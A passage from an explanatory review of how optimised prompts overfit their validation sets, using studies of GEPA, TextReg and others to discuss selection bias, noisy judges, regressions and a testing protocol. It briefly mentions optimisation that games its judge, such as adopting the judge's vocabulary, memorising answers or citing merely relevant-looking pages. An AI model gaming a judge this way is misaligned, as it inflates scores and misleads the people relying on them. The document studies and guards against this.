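In Lumer and colleagues' test, rewards had a standard deviation of about 0.29 from task to task, so an average over 24 tasks has a standard error of $0.29/\sqrt{24} \approx 0.059$. The highest of seven draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.35 standard deviations above the mean. If seven prompts are equally good and their scores vary independently, the highest-scoring prompt will therefore look about $1.35 \times 0.059 \approx 0.08$ better than it is, which is as large as the whole test gain in the first search.

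Real candidates' scores are correlated, because the candidates are tested on the same tasks and each is a rewrite of another. A hard task lowers all their scores, so it gives none of them an advantage. The test results imply a correlation of about 0.38 between the rewards of the original and winning prompts on the same task. If all seven candidates' scores were this correlated, the exaggeration would fall to $0.08 \times \sqrt{1-0.38} \approx 0.06$. Prompts that are close rewrites of each other probably have more strongly correlated scores, which would lower the exaggeration further.

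The validation gain in the first search exceeded the test gain by 0.123. The changes in each part of the reward show where most of the excess came from:

| Part of the reward | Change on 24 validation tasks | Change on 200 test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +0.125 | +0.030 |
| Link works | +0.094 | +0.086 |
| Page is relevant | +0.097 | +0.094 |
| Page supports the claim | +0.119 | +0.095 |
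| Numbering | 0.000 | −0.002 |

Citation scores improved by similar amounts on the validation and test sets, so that gain carried over almost completely. The large difference is in correct answers, which rose by three out of 24 on the validation set. A wrong answer scores zero, so three more correct reports scoring about 0.85 each add roughly 0.11 to the average. The smaller rise in correct answers on the test set added only about 0.025. Two or three questions can therefore account for most of the apparent overfitting.

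Lumer and colleagues attribute the excess to selection from a small sample with a noisy judge. The small sample is a convincing explanation, but the noisy judge is less so. When they rescored the candidates to produce this breakdown, the winning prompt's validation scores still implied a reward of about 0.85. In a separate experiment, the validation gain exceeded the test gain by 0.049 when they scored each output three times during the search, and by 0.043 when they scored each output once. These figures come from two searches per setting, but they suggest that scoring outputs repeatedly does not make up for having too few tasks.

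Using four times as many tasks would halve the standard error, but a budget of 240 rollouts would then cover only two full evaluations. Searching with a small validation set, then comparing the best few prompts on a fresh one, takes fewer rollouts.

### What the recipe and the feedback experiments show

Lumer and colleagues deleted the memorised answers from the winning prompt, along with two citation examples that contained answers, to find out how much of the gain came from rules that anyone could write down. The remaining rules are to put the answer first, give each claim its own citation, check that the cited page supports the claim, cite only pages in the collection, and number the citations in order.

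On 100 test tasks, the original prompt scored 0.684, the recipe 0.731 and the full winning prompt 0.767. The recipe recovered 0.047 of the 0.083 gain, or about 57%. Neither that 0.047 (95% interval −0.011 to 0.106) nor the remaining 0.036 was statistically significant on its own.

They call the recipe hand-written and conclude that someone who wrote down these rules would get most of the benefit. But the search had found the rules first, so the test doesn't show that a person would have thought of them. It also doesn't show that the deleted text was useless, since the reward was lower without it and the citation examples may have helped. A difference of 0.036 would take more than 500 tasks to detect reliably.

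The researchers also varied the feedback. The average gain on 120 test tasks was 0.075 when the reflector received separate comments on each part of the reward, but the average change was −0.021 when it received only the total. They conclude that the gain carries over to new topics because the feedback is detailed. This is plausible, since a total of 0.6 could result from either broken links or irrelevant pages.

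But each setting had only two searches, and one of the two that used a single score found no improvement. The negative average therefore comes from one prompt, which apparently lost about 0.04, a drop that could be due to chance with 120 tasks. The experiment is better evidence that a single score gives the reflector little information than that it makes prompts worse.

### When the judge is wrong

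Optimising against a judge can raise the reward without improving the work, as with the system described earlier that adopted its judge's vocabulary. Lumer and colleagues had reason to check for this because their agent, reflector and judges were all OpenAI models. They had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 12 test tasks, and the gain by its scores was 0.129, compared with 0.069 by the original judges' scores on the same tasks. This is reassuring, but 12 tasks are too few to rule out some exploitation of the judges.

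One of the researchers also labelled a sample of citations without seeing the judges' verdicts. The factual-support judge's verdicts matched these labels 80% of the time. In seven of its nine errors, it accepted a page on the right subject that didn't support the specific claim. Optimising against this judge could therefore favour pages that merely look relevant. Even with the winning prompt, the judge rated only 62% of citations as supporting their claims, and a stricter reader would probably have accepted fewer.

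*A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows* (2026) recommends treating the score that GEPA maximises as a calibration tool and reporting ordinary measures, such as precision and recall, on held-out records. For the research agent, the ordinary measure would be the share of citations that a person would accept after opening the cited page.

### Changes that an average hides

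Mitra and Mahmud used GPT-5 to optimise prompts for two smaller OpenAI models on five benchmarks. The 17 edited prompts that the searches returned gained an average of 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 on the test, so about two thirds of the gain carried over, though the paper also gives the figure as 61%. The optimiser could both read the validation questions and use them to select prompts, so the validation gains are likely to be somewhat exaggerated. Of the 12 prompts that improved on validation, nine also improved on the test, and the other three each answered one fewer test question correctly.

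The researchers also counted the test questions that went from wrong to right (recoveries) and from right to wrong (regressions). The difference between these counts gives the net change. Their sum, which the researchers call churn, is the number of questions whose result changed. Five of their results illustrate the range:

| Benchmark and model | Validation change | Test change | Recoveries | Regressions |
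|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUPA, GPT-4.1 Mini | +23.3 | +26.3 | 10 | 0 |
| IFBench, GPT-4.1 Mini | +14.3 | +23.8 | 12 | 2 |
| Hearsay, GPT-4.1 Mini | +20.0 | +2.0 | 7 | 6 |
| Hearsay, GPT-4o-mini | +12.0 | −2.0 | 8 | 9 |
| AIME, GPT-4.1 Mini | +6.2 | −3.3 | 3 | 4 |

The gains for GPT-4.1 Mini carried over well to the test set on PUPA and IFBench, which both have requirements that a prompt can spell out. The gains from the hearsay prompts carried over much less well. GPT-4.1 Mini's hearsay prompt, which sets out a sensible six-step legal procedure, raised the validation score from 19 to 24 out of 25. It raised the test score only from 35 to 36 out of 49, because it made almost as many correct answers wrong as it corrected.

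Ten further hearsay searches with GPT-4o-mini had a similar problem. Validation accuracy rose by an average of 3.6 points, while test accuracy fell by 5.5. All ten searches continued from the same first rewrite, so their results are not independent.

Some results would change between runs even if the prompt were not edited. When Mitra and Mahmud reran an unchanged prompt on the 42 IFBench test questions, one result changed. Ten changed when they used an edited prompt for the same model, so the edit probably caused most of the changes on that benchmark.

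Lumer and colleagues' agent also became worse at some tasks. Its reward rose on 287 test tasks, fell on 147 and stayed the same on 66. One reason is the rule to put the answer first, which usually helps but sometimes leads the agent to give a wrong answer where it had previously hedged. If those mistakes are serious, the original prompt may be the better choice despite its lower average reward.

### Rules that are too narrow

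A prompt may do well on new questions of the same kind and still fail when the task changes slightly. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, trace this to prompts that grow by accumulating special cases. For a task that involves counting objects, "list each item before counting" is useful for almost any question, while "count tomatoes as vegetables" matters only when there are tomatoes. They define the inefficiency of a prompt $p$ as

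$$I(p) = |p|\,\big(1-\bar{s}(p)\big)$$

where $|p|$ is its length in tokens and $\bar{s}(p)$ is the average share of inputs to which its rules apply. A prompt of 200 tokens whose rules apply to 80% of inputs scores 40, and one of 600 tokens whose rules apply to 30% scores 420. Memorised answers are an extreme case, because each applies to a single question.

TextReg doesn't compute this number. It uses a language model to filter out feedback that fits only a few examples and to check whether each rewrite has made the rules narrower. If a rewrite has made the prompt longer or narrower, TextReg tells the optimiser to compress or generalise it. Pandey and colleagues found that GEPA's final prompts were often about twice as long as the initial ones.

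Fu and colleagues optimised prompts on logic puzzles with three objects, then tested them on puzzles with five and seven. They also optimised prompts on one set of school mathematics problems and tested them on two others. They compared TextReg with TextGrad, a related optimiser called REVOLVE, and a fixed chain-of-thought prompt. The table gives accuracy averaged over four small models:

| Prompt | Logical deduction | Tracking swapped objects | Arithmetic |
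|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed chain-of-thought | 52.3 | 54.3 | 91.5 |
| TextGrad | 48.0 | 58.5 | 88.9 |
| REVOLVE | 49.1 | 60.5 | 90.8 |
| TextReg | 54.2 | 66.2 | 91.4 |

The TextGrad and REVOLVE prompts did worse than the fixed prompt on logical deduction and arithmetic, so optimisation hurt performance on average once the tasks had changed. TextReg avoided this, but its only large gain over the fixed prompt was on tracking.

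The cause of the loss is less clear, because the test changed both the model and the task. During optimisation, a fifth model, Qwen2.5 7B, ran the tasks. As the previous section explained, a prompt can lose its benefit on another model even if its rules are broad. Testing the same prompts on Qwen2.5 7B, with three objects and then with five, would show how much of the loss came from the harder puzzles.

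### Can theory limit how much a prompt overfits?

A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee that the error rate on new examples will probably not exceed a certain value. For a prompt $p$ tested on $m$ examples, a simple one has the form

$$R(p) \le \hat{R}(p) + \sqrt{\frac{-\ln P(p) + \ln(m/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Here $R(p)$ is the error rate on new examples, $\hat{R}(p)$ is the error rate on the $m$ examples, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. $P(p)$ is the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt's text before the search uses those examples. The guarantee is tighter for predictable prompts because there are few of them, so a search is less likely to find one that fits the examples by luck.

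Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) tried this approach on hate speech detection in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*. One search produced the prompt "Is this hate speech?", for which $-\ln P(p)$ was 17.4. A search for accuracy alone produced a 30-word sentence about prejudice, protected characteristics and intent, for which it was 83.3. With 160 examples and a 10% chance of failure, the square root is 0.28 for the short prompt and 0.53 for the long one.

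With a related formula, Madras and colleagues guaranteed an error rate of at most 46.8% for the short prompt. Its test error was 11.2%. The long prompt had a test error of only 14.1%, but its bound was 163%, which guarantees nothing. That bound was higher partly because the search had tried the long prompt on fewer examples, but it was still 95% after adjusting for this. The uncertainty ranges for the two test errors overlap, so the experiment doesn't show that the short prompt is better.

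A guarantee of 46.8% is too loose to replace a test set, but the formula helps explain why a page of oddly specific instructions deserves more suspicion than one plain sentence with the same score. The guarantee applies only to new examples from the same source, scored by the same rule, so it doesn't cover prompts that exploit the judge or a change of task.

### Cases where the gap was small

The original GEPA experiments compared validation and test scores. Earlier work had favoured worked examples over instructions, but the gap between the two scores was smaller for GEPA's instructions. GEPA's developers attribute this to better models and GEPA's design. Larger validation sets may also have helped. With 300 HotpotQA tasks and a pass rate of 60%, the standard error is about 0.03, half that for Lumer and colleagues' 24 tasks.

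Comparing a prompt's validation and test scores can also mislead, because the test may be easier or harder than the validation set. It is safer to compare its gains over the original prompt. In Lumer and colleagues' first search, the winning prompt scored 0.093 lower on the test than on validation. But the original prompt scored 0.030 higher on the test, so the test tasks were easier and validation overstated the gain by 0.123.

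GEPA restricts its optimiser's access to the content of the validation tasks. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026) does the same and never shows the reflector the validation notes or answers. This stops the reflector from copying the answers, but the optimiser still selects prompts by their validation scores, so the winning prompt's score can still be partly due to chance.

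*Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (Murin, 2026) found almost no gap in agreement between the hospital discharge summaries used to revise a prompt and held-out ones. Murin used three differently worded prompts to extract the same facts from the summaries. An automated procedure then revised one prompt to reduce its disagreements with the other two. Murin measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Median kappa was 0.70 on both the 150 summaries used for revision and the 150 held-out ones.

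The procedure ran for only two rounds, so selection had little chance to exaggerate the result. It cut the targeted disagreements from 547 to 75. The comparison with held-out summaries could still hide overfitting in the targeted fields, because it used a median over many fields and all three pairs of prompts. The prompts can also agree without being accurate, since all three can lead the model to the same mistake.

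### The same model on two harnesses

A score can depend heavily on the harness without being overfitted. Suppose a model scores 60% on a benchmark with the standard harness that the organisers use to compare models from different companies, and 95% with a harness that uses context-management features the model's developer designed.

The difference of 35 points would show that the model's result depends on how the scaffold manages its context. It wouldn't prove overfitting, because better context management could help with any long task. Researchers could test this by running the model with and without these features on other long tasks that the developer hadn't used to design them. The features would be too narrow if they helped only on the original benchmark, but if they helped on the other tasks too, results from the standard harness would understate what the model can do.

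Both scores could be useful. The higher one is more relevant to someone who plans to use the model with its developer's features, but comparing models requires the same harness for each.

### A testing protocol

The designer of the research agent could check an optimised prompt as follows:

1. Before the search, divide the questions by topic or source into training, validation and test sets. A random split could put two questions about the same article on both sides.
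2. Decide how large the test must be. In Lumer and colleagues' experiment, the change in reward varied between tasks with a standard deviation of about 0.32. At that level, an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.08 takes about $(2.8 \times 0.32/0.08)^2 \approx 125$ tasks. With 24 tasks, the 95% interval would extend about 0.13 on either side of the estimate.
3. Run the search at least three times with different seeds, and report every result. Reporting only the best search would bring back the selection problem at a higher level.
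4. Read the winning prompts and remove any memorised answers. Compare the shortened versions with the full ones on fresh validation questions, in case the deleted text was useful, and settle on a final prompt.
5. Run the original and final prompts on the same test questions, with the same model, scaffold and limits on output. Report the average gain with its interval, the recoveries and regressions, and the change in cost. Lumer and colleagues' winning prompt used about 32% more tokens per question, though they measured this on only six questions. Rerunning the original prompt shows how many results change by chance.
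6. Rescore a sample of reports with a judge from another company, and have people open the cited pages without knowing which prompt produced each report.
7. Try the prompt on questions of a different kind, such as medical questions if the search used news. Test a different model separately, so that a failure has only one possible cause.

A fair comparison between models also requires equal effort on each model's prompt. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests whether models can spot made-up citations, used GEPA to optimise a prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5 and reported results only on 831 test items that the optimiser had never seen. It compared Haiku with larger models that used the default prompt, a limitation the paper acknowledges. The larger models still scored higher, but if Haiku had overtaken them, it would have been unclear whether the model or its prompt was the reason.

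The designer can use the test set fairly only once. If a disappointing result leads to more edits, the test questions have influenced the prompt, and the next version needs new ones. The designer should also keep adding recent questions after deployment, because a memorised policy date can still earn full marks on old questions after the policy has changed.
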